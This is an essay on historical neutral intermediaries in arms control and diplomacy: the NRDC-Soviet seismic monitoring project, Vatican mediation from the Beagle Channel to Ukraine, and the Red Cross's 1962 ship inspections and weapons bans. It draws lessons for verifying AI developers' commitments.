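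The results do not apply everywhere. Given and colleagues found much weaker signals relative to noise in a similar experiment in Nevada, so Kazakhstan was a favourable setting. Results from three stations around a known test site are also weak evidence that stations could detect a secret test a thousand kilometres away. And after detecting one of the smallest events, an analyst still has to tell whether it was a nuclear explosion or a mine blast.

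### Restrictions by both governments

When the Americans arrived in Moscow in early July 1986 with 20 tons of equipment, they learned they could not go to the test area. Cochran and a Soviet academician negotiated a memorandum stating that recording nuclear tests was "not necessary to the success of the joint research". That removed the most sensitive issue and allowed the team to travel to Karkaralinsk, though it never gained access to the test site.

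The concession was easy for the Soviet Union to make while it was not testing. But the moratorium expired on 1 January 1987, and after an American test in early February Gorbachev said he was no longer bound by it. Later that month Soviet officials ordered the Americans to switch off their equipment for at least three days, as The Press reported in *Soviets to resume N-testing* (1987). The Soviet Union put the yield of the test that followed at below 20 kilotons, and *Soviet N-test attacked* (1987) cites Swedish monitors who located it from outside the country. Switching off the stations could not keep the test secret, but it deprived the seismologists of a close-range record of a Soviet nuclear explosion, which would have helped to settle the argument about yields.

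The American government was restrictive too. Soviet seismologists came to the United States in November 1986 to choose sites for the matching stations, but the State Department would not let them enter Nevada, so they had to choose from materials their American colleagues supplied. The administration had offered to let them in if they first watched an American nuclear test and a demonstration of CORRTEX, its preferred method of measuring yields. The stations, two in Nevada and one in California, began operating in early 1988, and a Soviet delegation was able to visit that year.

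### The governments' own experiment

CORRTEX measures an explosion with an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The expanding shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed of the crushing indicates the yield. Someone has to drill the hole and lay the cable beforehand, so the method works only on tests that a government has announced. It could help enforce a 150-kiloton limit but could not detect a secret test under a complete ban.

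In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each government exploded a nuclear device at its own test site and let specialists from the other side measure the yield with CORRTEX. Van der Vink and Paine cite press reports that CORRTEX measured the Nevada explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit, while distant Soviet seismic stations measured it at 140. The State Department said the test had complied, which was probably true because CORRTEX was accurate only to within about 30 percent. But American officials had refused to make the same allowance for error in seismic readings of Soviet tests.

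Reagan first invited Soviet experts to see CORRTEX in April 1986, a month before the NRDC signed any agreement, so the official experiment should not be assumed to be a consequence of the unofficial one. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, wrote in 1988 that some in government valued CORRTEX for its limitations, since time spent on it would delay a complete ban. The experiment still helped produce a new verification protocol, signed in June 1990, for the 1974 treaty. The protocol allowed both on-site measurement and the use of three seismic stations in the testing country, so an official agreement now included the method the NRDC had demonstrated.

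### A warhead in the Black Sea

By then Cochran and Velikhov had run a second demonstration. Moscow wanted to limit American nuclear cruise missiles at sea, and American negotiators answered that nobody could tell a nuclear missile from a conventional one without intrusive inspection. Velikhov obtained the use of the Soviet cruiser *Slava* for one day, 5 July 1989, with a nuclear-armed missile in one of its launchers. An American team measured gamma rays from the warhead, and a Soviet helicopter with a neutron detector detected its plutonium from up to 70 metres away. Soviet physicists later disclosed that they had flown the same system over American nuclear-armed ships.

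The warhead-detection experiment was weaker evidence for verification than the seismic work. Cochran said in the oral history that the helicopter could detect warheads but not necessarily count them, and that he had known beforehand that such methods could not verify a ban on warheads aboard ships. Someone on the Soviet side had told Velikhov that an instrument could detect a warhead from a mile away, and the experiment showed that this was an exaggeration.

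### What changed in Washington

The clearest political effect was a House of Representatives vote on 8 August 1986, a month after the first station opened. The House voted to cut off money for all but the smallest nuclear tests for a year, provided that the Soviet Union also refrained. The NRDC credited its project with the vote. One direct link was Christopher Paine, then a congressional aide, who had attended the Moscow workshop and worked on the measure. But the vote may also have been influenced by the mass movement against nuclear weapons, which had been active for years, and by the Chernobyl reactor explosion that April. House and Senate negotiators dropped the measure before the autumn summit in Iceland.

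Reagan never joined the Soviet moratorium, and American tests continued until Congress halted them in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Governments concluded a comprehensive test ban treaty in 1996, but it cannot enter into force until the United States and eight other states ratify it.

Participants told Amramina and Pilipenko that specialists already knew most of the results, including the difference in rock that explained the supposed violations. But because the project was public, nobody could plausibly claim after July 1986 that Moscow would never allow American instruments near its test site, or that such instruments could not detect small explosions there. An unofficial body can evidently demonstrate verification before governments accept it, and the same might be true of checks on AI developers' commitments.

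But a demonstration can only persuade people whose objections are sincere. Van der Vink and Paine argue that the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to go on designing and testing weapons, and used verification as a reason for delay. The Reagan administration's behaviour in 1987 fits this argument. Members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install twelve stations in the Soviet Union to continue the NRDC's work. The White House rejected the proposal while an administration witness complained to the Senate that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory.

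Scientists continued the work through a joint programme that an American university consortium and the US Geological Survey set up with the Soviet Academy of Sciences in April 1988. It planned about twenty stations across the Soviet Union. The NRDC had said from the start that it would like the US government to take over its project, and this programme came close to that.

### An academy that answered to its government

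The NRDC called itself an "honest broker", although it openly wanted a test ban. Its partner, the Soviet Academy, was even less detached. The Los Angeles Times, in *Nuclear Test Monitor Finds Going Smooth in Soviet Union* (1986), described it as "directed by the Soviet government". On 9 July 1986, the day the first station opened, the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee (1986) passed a resolution that approved the project and appointed Velikhov to lead the Soviet side. The resolution also told the party's propaganda department to promote the project by arranging an interview with Velikhov in *Pravda* and a television report with the American scientists.

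Cochran remembers Velikhov as a risk-taker who invited the Americans before he had all the permissions he needed and "never got them". The resolution shows that he did get top-level approval, six weeks after he signed. Both accounts can be true if the permission he never got was for recording Soviet tests. Amramina and Pilipenko write that the Soviet defence ministry and the ministry that built nuclear weapons both opposed monitoring agreements with the United States. Citing Kai-Henrik Barth's 2006 study of scientists as transnational arms control advocates, they add that Gorbachev saw the project as a chance to show Washington that he was serious.

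*A Common Language of the Earth* (Amramina, 2021) argues that mid-level scientists drove much of the Soviet-American work in the earth sciences, despite official control. It relies partly on interviews with participants, who may remember their own initiative better than the decisions of officials they never met. In the monitoring project, the scientists supplied the idea and the skill, but only the state could open a closed region of Kazakhstan to foreigners. If the Soviet Academy of Sciences had been as independent of the state as its American counterpart, it probably could not have offered that access.

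The connection made the project look like propaganda, and the resolution shows that it partly was. The connection did less damage here than at Pugwash, because American seismologists chose the instruments and could examine the recordings themselves. At Pugwash, an outsider had to judge whether a Soviet delegate meant what he said. Sceptics could still object that Soviet staff ran two of the three stations. That was acceptable in a demonstration, but a treaty would have needed safeguards against tampering.

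Openness could also embarrass the Soviet government. In 1987 Velikhov took Cochran and three members of Congress to a disputed radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. They concluded that it was built for early warning and, contrary to the Pentagon's allegation, could not manage a missile defence. But its inland location still violated the ABM Treaty. Two years later the Soviet foreign minister admitted the violation, and the government began to tear the radar down.

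## Papal mediation between states: the Beagle Channel, nuclear arms and Cuba

The scientists who worked on test bans understood the weapons in dispute better than most diplomats. Popes have had no such expertise, yet governments have several times accepted the Holy See's help. Its best-documented success came between 1978 and 1984, when it mediated between Argentina and Chile, which had nearly gone to war over three small islands. On nuclear weapons, the Holy See has mostly appealed for restraint and carried messages, and the effects of those efforts are much harder to establish.

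### An arbitration that Argentina rejected

Picton, Nueva and Lennox lie near the eastern mouth of the Beagle Channel, at the southern tip of South America. An 1881 treaty gave Chile all the islands south of the channel but did not specify where the channel ended. Laudy explains in *The Vatican Mediation of the Beagle Channel Dispute* that changes in the law of the sea had made the barren islands more valuable. In 1881 a coastal state controlled the water up to three miles out. By the late 1970s governments widely accepted a 200-mile economic zone, so the islands could bring fisheries, possibly oil and gas, and a stronger claim to part of Antarctica.

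In 1971 Argentina and Chile agreed to binding arbitration by the British Crown, with five judges from the International Court of Justice deciding the case. The award, announced on 2 May 1977, gave all three islands to Chile and allowed nine months to put it into effect. Argentina declared it void on 25 January 1978, and nobody could enforce it.

Direct talks broke down at the end of October, and both countries mobilised their armed forces. Chile wanted to go to the International Court, but Argentina told Chile it would treat this as a cause for war. Chile then suggested mediation. The two foreign ministers met in Buenos Aires on 12 December and agreed within minutes that the Pope should mediate. Argentina's president, Jorge Videla, had approved the choice, but later that day the junta stripped him of his authority, and the agreement collapsed.

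Chile had won the arbitration and wanted a mediator whose proposals Argentina could not ignore, while Argentina wanted one who would not feel bound by the award. The Pope suited both governments because the Holy See had no stake in the islands and had great influence in two overwhelmingly Catholic countries.

### Samoré's visits and the Act of Montevideo

According to one report that Laudy cites, Argentina planned to invade the islands on 22 December but postponed the attack by a day because of bad weather. On the morning of 23 December, John Paul II told both governments that he was sending an envoy. He already knew of the invasion plan from his nuncio in Buenos Aires, but had apparently meant to wait until after Christmas to act. Around 19 December, the American ambassador to Chile, George Landau, warned the Vatican that US intelligence expected an attack very soon. Laudy thinks the warning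 may have brought the Pope's intervention forward by a few critical days, so without US intelligence it might have come too late.

The envoy, Cardinal Antonio Samoré, reached South America on 26 December and crossed the Andes four times in less than two weeks. Officially he was there only to gather information and pass on proposals, but after a week of questioning both governments he began carrying messages between them, and eventually drafted proposals himself. Chile was already willing to accept papal mediation without conditions, so he had little to negotiate there. He still spent as much time with General Augusto Pinochet, Chile's ruler, as with Videla, to look neutral.

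On 8 January 1979 the foreign ministers signed the Act of Montevideo, which asked the Pope to mediate and renounced the use of force. Time reported that they also promised to reduce the military build-up along their 2,600-mile border. Samoré had kept troop withdrawals out of earlier discussions because he feared hard-liners in the Argentine military would reject the whole agreement. He added the clauses on force and withdrawal himself, and the two delegations first saw them when they arrived to sign. The Argentines accepted after long deliberation. Presenting the clauses this way was a considerable risk for an envoy on a mission of good offices, and it would be hard to repeat with parties less afraid of embarrassing the mediator.

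Every negotiator Laudy interviewed believed that the two countries would have gone to war that summer if the Vatican had not intervened. Participants in a successful mediation may overstate its effect, but the reported invasion date supports their view. The intervention also gave Videla a way to back down. He had told the nuncio that extremists in the junta would replace him if he did not order the invasion. Giving in to the Pope was presumably less humiliating than giving in to Chile, so the mediator could take blame that would otherwise have fallen on Videla.

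### Keeping the talks alive

The formal mediation opened in Rome on 4 May 1979. Samoré usually met the delegations separately and removed inflammatory language from their proposals before passing them on. He promised that no concession would bind anyone until both sides had signed a treaty. He questioned each side closely and told the other very little, much like the confidential mediator in the model by Hörner and colleagues. Several negotiators admired the technique, but Laudy concludes that it neither changed the course of the talks much nor sped them up. Better information could not produce a deal because no terms were acceptable to both sides. Chile would rather go to court, even at the risk of war, than give up any island, and Argentina would rather fight than settle without one.

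After more than a year of stalemate, the Pope presented his own proposal on 12 December 1980. Chile would keep all the islands, and Argentina would have limited facilities on them and navigation rights. In a large area of ocean called the Sea of Peace, Chile would control a narrow band of water and Argentina a much wider one, and they would share the resources of both. Chile accepted within a month. Argentina never formally replied, but in March 1981 it sent a note with serious objections: it would receive no islands, and Chile would extend too far into the Atlantic.

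Francisco Orrego, a Chilean negotiator, thinks the Vatican expected both sides to accept. He suspects that an Argentine delegate gave a personal view that the mediators mistook for his government's. General Ricardo Echeverry Boneo, who represented Argentina, says he told Samoré to accept communications only from him. If Orrego is right, the mistake resembles the confusion over inspection numbers in the test-ban talks, though this channel was official.

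Most of the negotiators still found the proposal valuable as a basis for later talks. Argentina also found it awkward to reject outright. Laudy argues that the junta might have felt free to dismiss a plan from Henry Kissinger or the king of Spain and threaten war again. The Pope, unlike most mediators, had a following inside both countries. Samoré criticised their leaders in the press when they were stubborn, and the Church organised peace rallies, pilgrimages and special masses. Both countries were dictatorships on poor terms with the Church, but their rulers could not ignore public opinion entirely.

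Samoré spent much of the next two years preventing other disputes from wrecking the mediation. In the spring of 1981 the two governments arrested each other's officials and Argentina closed the border. They released the prisoners and reopened the border after an appeal from the Pope. In January 1982 Argentina announced that it would not renew a treaty that gave Chile the right to go to the International Court. Chile would have had to file its case before the end of the year or lose the chance, and filing could have started a war. After nine months of separate negotiations, both sides agreed to extend the treaty for this dispute alone.

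Delay was valuable even without progress on the islands. Suppose, for illustration, that each year of stalemate carried a 10 percent chance of war. Over the five years after Montevideo, the total risk would be about 41 percent. If mediation reduced the yearly risk to 2 percent, the total would be just under 10 percent. Some scholars advise mediators to withdraw when talks fail, so that the parties learn to value mediation. Laudy answers that withdrawal may suit a war already under way, but not a fragile peace that the mediator's departure could end.

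### What the new Argentine government changed

Argentina lost the Falklands War to Britain in 1982. The defeat discredited the junta and its territorial ambitions, and Raúl Alfonsín, who had promised voters an end to the conflict with Chile, became president in December 1983. His government wanted to reduce the power and cost of the armed forces, and a settled border would make that easier. It therefore had less use for the Beagle Channel islands than the generals did. This made a deal possible, and Argentine negotiators told Laudy that nobody could have reached one earlier.

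Some of the terms came from the negotiators themselves. In July 1983 the Chilean negotiator Santiago Benadava and Argentina's ambassador to the Netherlands, Julio Barberi, met in The Hague and drafted an unofficial revision of the Pope's proposal. Argentina would give up the islands and the facilities on them, while Chile would give up its share of the resources in the Argentine zone and accept a fairly narrow territorial sea. This removed the sharing rules, which negotiators on both sides had thought were probably unworkable.

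Under Alfonsín the delegations mostly negotiated directly, and did much of the work in South America. Samoré had died in February 1983, and Cardinal Agostino Casaroli, the Vatican's secretary of state, led the final stage. On 11 June 1984 he gave both sides what he called the Vatican's last proposal and told them that rejecting it would end the mediation. The Vatican was known for its patience, and it made this threat only once both governments wanted to finish. Both accepted the proposal. More than 80 percent of Argentine voters approved the treaty in a non-binding referendum on 25 November, and the foreign ministers signed it four days later.

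Garrett (2018), in *The Beagle Channel*, credits the settlement to the negotiators of both countries, the Vatican mediators and Alfonsín. Laudy's evidence supports a more precise division of that credit. The Vatican very probably prevented a war in 1978 and then kept the talks going until Argentina had a government that could settle. It did not bring that government to power or persuade the junta to give up the islands. Muzas (2023) notes in *A Bottle of Wisdom, a Barrel of Prudence* that Chile and Argentina remain at peace. Waiting was a good strategy partly because neither side could gain a decisive advantage during the talks, which may not be true of AI developers.

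### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, after the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. American and Soviet private citizens were then meeting at a conference in Andover, Massachusetts. Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor and a leading campaigner against nuclear tests, describes in *The improbable triumvirate* (1971) how the conference became a channel to the Vatican. Felix Morlion, a Catholic priest who ran a university in Rome, came to it with the idea of a papal intervention. He thought each side could consider a proposal from the Pope that it would automatically reject from its rival.

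Morlion telephoned the Vatican and learned that Pope John XXIII wanted to help. One possible proposal was for the Soviet Union to withdraw its military shipping while the United States lifted the blockade. A Soviet delegate called Moscow and reported that Khrushchev accepted it completely. Cousins called the White House, where Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen told him that the president welcomed the Pope's help, but that the missiles already in Cuba were the central problem and had to go.

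The Pope therefore left the proposal out of his appeal. Vatican Radio's *Blessed John XXIII* (2013) recounts that he spoke in French on the radio on 25 October and asked leaders to hear the world's cry for peace. The intermediaries had consulted both governments first, which ensured that neither would object to the appeal but also removed anything specific enough to settle the crisis. On 28 October, Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles.

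The main evidence that the appeal mattered is that Khrushchev told Cousins that December it had been "a real ray of light". He had reason to praise it generously, since Chinese communists were accusing him of surrender and the Pope's praise made the withdrawal look statesmanlike. When he explained the decision to the Supreme Soviet the day before, he stressed the danger of nuclear war and Kennedy's assurance that the United States would not invade Cuba. Kennedy had also secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey. The appeal may have made it easier for Khrushchev to retreat, but Kennedy's promises gave him something in return. The Soviet press presented the appeal as proof that the Pope was turning against the West, much as it had used favourable statements from Pugwash.

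### Norman Cousins as a messenger

The contacts at Andover led Morlion to propose Cousins as a go-between for the Vatican and the Kremlin, and the Soviet government agreed. Cousins informed the White House, met Kennedy, and flew to Rome and then Moscow in December 1962. Vatican officials wanted total secrecy and warned that all sides would probably have to disown the mission if the press found out.

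To carry messages accurately, Cousins asked for an interpreter he trusted and rehearsed with him for five hours the night before he met Khrushchev. They found at least three dozen terms with no exact Russian equivalent and worked out how to explain each one. The scientists who discussed inspection numbers seem to have taken less care.

The Vatican's most specific request was for the release of Josyf Slipyi, a Ukrainian Catholic archbishop whom the Soviet authorities had imprisoned for eighteen years. Khrushchev at first refused because he expected headlines about communist torture. Patriyarkhat's *The improbable triumvirate*, the second part of Cousins's memoir, recounts that Cousins assured him the Pope did not want the archbishop for propaganda. Soon after Cousins returned home, the Soviet ambassador told him that Khrushchev had ordered the release. The release is the clearest effect of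 the papal channel. The request was small and humanitarian, and the Soviet Union gave up no military advantage by granting it.

The effect on arms control was less direct. Kennedy had asked Cousins to persuade Khrushchev that the United States wanted better relations. Khrushchev replied that he would accept reasonable inspections under a test ban, but not "snooping" unrelated to it. Wittner's *Looking Back* reports that he sent Kennedy a long letter about the ban five days after the meeting. But early in 1963 the talks stalled over the number of inspections, which left Khrushchev feeling betrayed.

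Kennedy sent Cousins back to Khrushchev in April. They talked for six hours, and Khrushchev accepted that the dispute was "an honest misunderstanding", but said the next move was up to Kennedy. Cousins then urged Kennedy to make a major speech on ending the Cold War and helped draft it. Kennedy gave the speech at American University on 10 June 1963, and negotiators agreed on the limited test ban the following month.

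Wittner treats Cousins as critical to the treaty, and the records of Cousins's meetings are better evidence of influence than the equivalent records for Pugwash. It is less clear how much credit the Pope deserves. The Vatican's mission gave Cousins his first private meeting with Khrushchev, but Kennedy supplied the message about the test ban and sent him on the second trip. Cousins also openly advocated a ban. Neither leader seems to have minded, perhaps because both wanted a ban and needed him mainly to explain the other's intentions. He helped to clear up the misunderstanding over inspections, but the two sides still did not agree on a number.

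### The encyclical and the Pontifical Academy

In April 1963, less than two months before he died, John XXIII published *Pacem in Terris*, an encyclical (a formal papal letter) on peace. It called for a ban on nuclear weapons and a disarmament programme "with an effective system of mutual control", in a passage Wiaterek quotes in *Could the Vatican mediate US-China AI peace?* Kennedy publicly praised the letter that month. The letter may have helped make disarmament respectable among Catholics who distrusted any agreement with communists. But Wittner traces Kennedy's June speech to Cousins's suggestion, and the treaty did not contain the general disarmament the Pope had asked for.

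Almost twenty years later, in October 1981, the Pontifical Academy of Sciences issued a statement on the consequences of nuclear war. The Academy, which advises the Pope and admits members of any faith or none, said that doctors could do very little for the victims, so prevention was the only remedy. In December John Paul II sent delegations of scientists to present the findings to the leaders of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France, and to the president of the UN General Assembly. Few private groups of scientists could have arranged all these meetings at once.

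In September 1982 the Academy brought together leading members of scientific academies from both sides of the Cold War. In a joint declaration, they asked governments never to be the first to use nuclear weapons and to seek verifiable limits on them. Scientists from rival countries were able to agree on a text with some technical substance, but there is little sign that it changed any government's policy. The Soviet Union had already promised in June not to use nuclear weapons first, and the United States did not make the same promise. In late 1983 the United States began deploying new missiles in Western Europe, and Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks on limiting such weapons.

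The Academy's delegations had expert knowledge and access to leaders, but unlike Cousins, who had no official position, they were not carrying an offer from one government to another.

### Cuba and the United States in 2014

The United States and Cuba were already negotiating when the Holy See helped them restore diplomatic relations. Their officials had been meeting secretly since June 2013, mostly in Canada. They were discussing prisoners, including Alan Gross, an American contractor jailed in Cuba, and Cuban intelligence agents in American prisons. Both governments had political reasons to keep the talks secret, and each had to consider whether the other would carry out its part of an unpopular deal.

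In the summer of 2014 Pope Francis wrote to Presidents Barack Obama and Raúl Castro, urging them to resolve the prisoners' cases and begin a new phase in relations. Cardinal Jaime Ortega, the archbishop of Havana, delivered the letters by hand. In October the Vatican received delegations from both countries, which reviewed their commitments in front of Vatican officials. Obama and Castro announced the agreement on 17 December, and both publicly thanked the Pope.

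The letters probably helped to finish negotiations that were already a year old, by giving both presidents a respected supporter for a decision that many of their own people would dislike. The Vatican was also useful as a witness, because a government that broke its promises would have done so in front of an institution that both sides respected and that had heard the promises directly. That protection was strongest for commitments that the parties could carry out quickly, such as exchanging prisoners.

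The embassies reopened in July 2015, but Congress kept the American trade embargo in place, and in 2017 President Donald Trump reversed parts of Obama's policy. Although the Holy See could confirm what the two governments had promised in 2014, it could not hold later governments to those promises.

### The offer to Russia and Ukraine

In May 2025, soon after his election, Pope Leo XIV offered the Vatican as a place for Russia and Ukraine to hold peace talks. Ukrinform's *Pope proposes holding Ukraine-Russia talks at Vatican* reported that Vladimir Putin had just stayed away from a meeting in Istanbul that he had suggested. According to America Magazine, Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, told Vatican News that Leo was proposing "a neutral, protected venue" and not a mediator, which neither side had requested.

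Russia was unenthusiastic even about the venue. On 23 May its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said it would be "a bit inelegant" for Orthodox countries to discuss the causes of the war on a Catholic platform (National Catholic Reporter, 2025). The objection may have been a pretext, but religion was an important difference from the Beagle Channel dispute, in which John Paul II could appeal to large Catholic populations in both Argentina and Chile. Leo had no comparable following in Russia.

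In an interview published in September 2025, Leo distinguished mediation from speaking out for peace (Allen, 2025, *In interview with Crux correspondent, Pope talks Ukraine, synodality, polarization, World Cup*). He said he was well aware of the implications of hosting such talks, and that other actors would have to "push hard enough" to make the warring parties look for another way. National Catholic Register's *Can Pope Leo Help Stop the 'AI Arms Race'?* (2026) summarised his position as a lack of political leverage. The church historian Massimo Faggioli is more sceptical, arguing that the international community may accept peacemaking by Catholic organisations but does not accept the Holy See itself as a real mediator between countries at war (quoted in Religion Watch, *Vatican seeking new diplomatic role under Leo XIV*).

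Faggioli's claim is too broad if it includes disputes like the Beagle Channel, in which fighting had not begun. It fits Ukraine better. By September 2026 the United States was leading attempts to restart negotiations, and Leo was supporting them with public appeals (Arocho Esteves, 2026, *Pope Leo expresses hope Ukraine, Russia negotiations bear fruit*).

The Holy See has meanwhile continued to work on narrower humanitarian problems. When Leo met President Volodymyr Zelenskyy in December 2025, they discussed prisoners of war and the return of Ukrainian children to their families, according to USCCB's *Dialogue, diplomacy can lead to just, lasting peace in Ukraine, pope says* (2025). O'Connell's *Pope Leo is sending two special envoys to Ukraine* (2026) reported that Leo sent a cardinal and an archbishop to Ukraine in July 2026 to continue peace efforts begun under Francis. In October he telephoned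 Putin from a hospital in Rome, where he was recovering from surgery, and asked for a truce in one besieged city, according to Euronews' *Pope Leo XIV urges Putin to agree to truce in besieged Oleshky* (2026).

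## The Red Cross as neutral intermediary and promoter of weapons bans

On 25 October 1962, the day John XXIII made his radio appeal over Cuba, the ICRC told the United Nations that it was willing to help. Within days both superpowers had agreed to let Red Cross inspectors board Soviet ships. The inspections never took place, but few moral institutions have come so close to verifying an agreement between nuclear powers. The ICRC has also campaigned against particular weapons for more than a century. It helped to obtain a ban on blinding lasers in 1995, but in November 2026 it failed to get negotiations on an autonomous weapons treaty. States made both decisions under the same convention, which allows any one of them to block an agreement.

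### How the committee gains access, and what it gives up

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 entitle ICRC delegates to visit prisoners of war and interned civilians and to talk to them without witnesses. In civil wars the committee can only offer its services, and a government may refuse. Even where delegates have a legal right to visit, they depend on the cooperation of the people who run the prisons. They get it largely because the committee takes no position on who is right in a war, and because they report what they find privately to the authority responsible. The committee rarely accuses a government in public, and generally only if violations are serious and repeated, private appeals have failed, and publicity would help the victims.

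Courts have protected this confidentiality. In 1999 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia ruled that a former ICRC interpreter could not testify about what he had learned in his work. A broker between AI companies could not count on such protection, and companies might hesitate to confide in someone whose notes a court could demand.

The ICRC's discretion has sometimes had terrible consequences. In October 1942 its members debated a public appeal that would have alluded to the deportation of civilians, and decided not to issue it. The ICRC now regards its response to the Holocaust as the greatest failure in its history. In October 2003 its delegates found naked detainees in dark, empty cells at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq and complained privately to the American authorities. Most of the public learned of the abuse the following April, when an American television network showed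 photographs.

Confidentiality would also limit the committee's usefulness as a verifier. A prison visit can succeed if only the jailer hears the criticism, because the aim is to change the jailer's behaviour. But rivals who have promised restraint need to know whether the others are complying. If an inspector reports a violation only to the company responsible, the other companies can't respond or safely keep holding back. A verifier of AI companies' promises would therefore have to agree in advance what it would disclose and to whom, while keeping the companies' technical secrets.

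### The ship inspections of 1962

*The ICRC and the 1962 Cuban missile crisis* (Fischer, 2001) uses American, Soviet and UN records to show that many Western journalists at the time were wrong to believe that Khrushchev had asked for the Red Cross so that inspections would look humanitarian. On the evening of 25 October, an ICRC official visited the UN's European office in Geneva on behalf of the committee's president, Léopold Boissier, and informally offered help. The next day U Thant, the acting UN Secretary-General, suggested to the Soviet delegate that ICRC representatives might check ships arriving in Cuba. The United States was prepared to suspend its blockade for two or three weeks if someone could make sure the ships carried no weapons.

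Kennedy and Khrushchev reached their agreement on 28 October through direct messages. The next day U Thant raised the inspections again, and the Soviet Union agreed to let Red Cross representatives board its ships. The Americans agreed too, provided all the inspectors were Swiss. Boissier accepted in principle that afternoon, but he wanted a formal request from all three governments, including Cuba's.

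Cuba's consent was the hardest to get. Khrushchev had settled with Kennedy without consulting Fidel Castro, who was furious and refused to allow inspectors on Cuban territory or in Cuban ports. But Castro said inspections on the high seas were the Soviet Union's business and he would not oppose them. That was enough for the ICRC's task, though his ban on inspectors in Cuba prevented the UN from checking the missile sites.

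Some committee members rejected the UN's request for about thirty inspectors outright. The majority sent a former ICRC president, Paul Rüegger, to New York to negotiate terms. On 6 November he proposed that the committee recruit the inspectors and station them on neutral ships, while the UN supervised them and took responsibility for the operation. Inspectors who could not do their work would report to UN headquarters, so the UN would have handled any confrontation while the committee contributed its people and reputation.

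The American delegates liked the plan and produced a list of Swedish ships for hire. But on 7 November the Soviet delegate told Rüegger that inspections would be unnecessary after 10 November, when the last missiles were due to leave Cuba. Rüegger needed "a good week" to get his inspectors into position, so they could not have started before about 14 November, after the missiles were due to be gone. He flew home on the 10th with the terms fully negotiated.

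By then the superpowers had found a simpler way to verify the withdrawal. Soviet crews carried the missiles on deck and uncovered them, and American ships came alongside to count and photograph them. The first check took place on 7 November, the day of Rüegger's main meetings. The blockade lasted until 20 November, so Red Cross inspectors could still have replaced it before then if Moscow had wanted them.

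The committee had the consent of all three governments but no trained inspectors, no ships and no established procedure. AI developers could also agree on a verifier and then find that it needed months to hire engineers and learn how to inspect a data centre. The delay mattered in 1962 because the superpowers could check the missiles themselves instead of waiting. Competing companies would find it harder to check each other, since a rival's inspector could learn valuable secrets, so they may need an outsider more.

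Fischer concludes that Rüegger's mission had little influence on the crisis, although it started an argument about the committee's purpose. The president of the French Red Cross wanted a fifth Geneva Convention that would put the ICRC in charge of monitoring a nuclear test ban. Willy Bretscher, a Swiss member of parliament, warned in a newspaper editorial that political inspections would compromise the neutrality on which the committee's humanitarian work depended. The committee itself was proud of the request, and in the *Annual Report of the International Committee* it described the episode as "a striking manifestation of the moral authority" it enjoyed.

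The committee eventually decided to offer good offices of this kind again only on four conditions. There had to be a danger of nuclear war, the UN had to declare itself unable to intervene, the mission had to be effective and consistent with Red Cross principles, and every party had to accept the committee's terms.

### Poison gas

The committee had taken a more public position on poison gas. In February 1918 it appealed to the governments fighting the First World War to stop using gas. Both sides deplored its use in their replies and blamed each other for it, but kept using it until the armistice.

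In 1925 governments signed the Geneva Protocol, which prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war. The ICRC had helped keep attention on the subject, but public revulsion and the experience of veterans probably mattered more. The Protocol allowed states to make and store the weapons, and many states reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Italy broke it in Ethiopia in 1935–36. In the Second World War, the main armies in Europe had large stocks of gas but did not use them on the battlefield. Historians usually credit much of this restraint to fear of retaliation. The Protocol made clear which act would provoke retaliation, and the armies' stockpiles gave them the means to carry it out.

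### The ban on blinding lasers

In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare the use of laser weapons against people illegal. A few states with an interest in such weapons objected, and most of the others thought the weapons were science fiction. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) describes how the ICRC then spent almost a decade changing governments' minds. Doswald-Beck was deputy head of the ICRC's legal division, so this is an insider's account, but it is detailed and gives other campaigners plenty of credit.

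The committee first collected evidence at four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. Participants considered whether anybody was likely to mass-produce the weapons, and then studied their technical and medical effects. Governments that opposed any rule said a soldier would rather lose his sight than his life, and that many ordinary combat injuries were just as bad. At the third meeting, the experts therefore reviewed statistics on war wounds and compared the psychological effects of different disabilities. At the last meeting, they disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited blinding, but a large majority favoured a specific rule. They suggested adding it to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with a separate protocol for each type of weapon.

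The evidence alone did not persuade governments. Countries preparing a conference to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons wanted to discuss landmines, and only persistent Swedish pressure made room for a new protocol on blinding lasers. The ICRC published a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Its delegates visited capitals, while national Red Cross societies, doctors and veterans' groups lobbied governments. At a preparatory meeting in January 1995, twenty-five countries spoke in favour of a protocol and only the United States opposed one. According to Human Rights Watch, American military lawyers had concluded that deliberately blinding enemy soldiers was legal.

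At an arms fair that spring, the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser that could injure an enemy's eyes. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people permanently from up to a kilometre away. Doswald-Beck thinks these developments helped the campaign, because indifferent governments saw that the weapons were real and would spread quickly. In May, Human Rights Watch published a report on the American programmes, which prompted a high-level review at the Pentagon. Fifty-one members of Congress wrote to the Secretary of Defense in July. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference, he announced that the United States would support a ban.

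Delegates adopted the protocol on 13 October 1995 after only four half-day sessions on the subject. The ICRC had wanted to outlaw blinding as a method of warfare with any weapon. Several governments would accept only a ban on a particular type of laser, partly to protect the lasers their armies used to measure distances and guide weapons. The American draft covered lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. France took this to mean lasers with no other purpose, which would have exempted any weapon that could also disable optical equipment. The ICRC's delegate persuaded the conference to state that the ban applied even if blinding was only one of a laser's combat functions.

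Defining blindness was also difficult. Some delegations insisted on a number so they could establish whether a violation had occurred, and proposed the standard eye-chart score. John Marshall, an eye specialist whom the ICRC brought to Vienna, explained that the score measures how blurred vision is, whereas a laser destroys parts of the retina. The delegates kept the number, a score below 20/200, and added a description of serious and irreversible loss of sight. People who write limits for AI training may face the same choice between a number that is easy to check and a description that reflects the danger more accurately.

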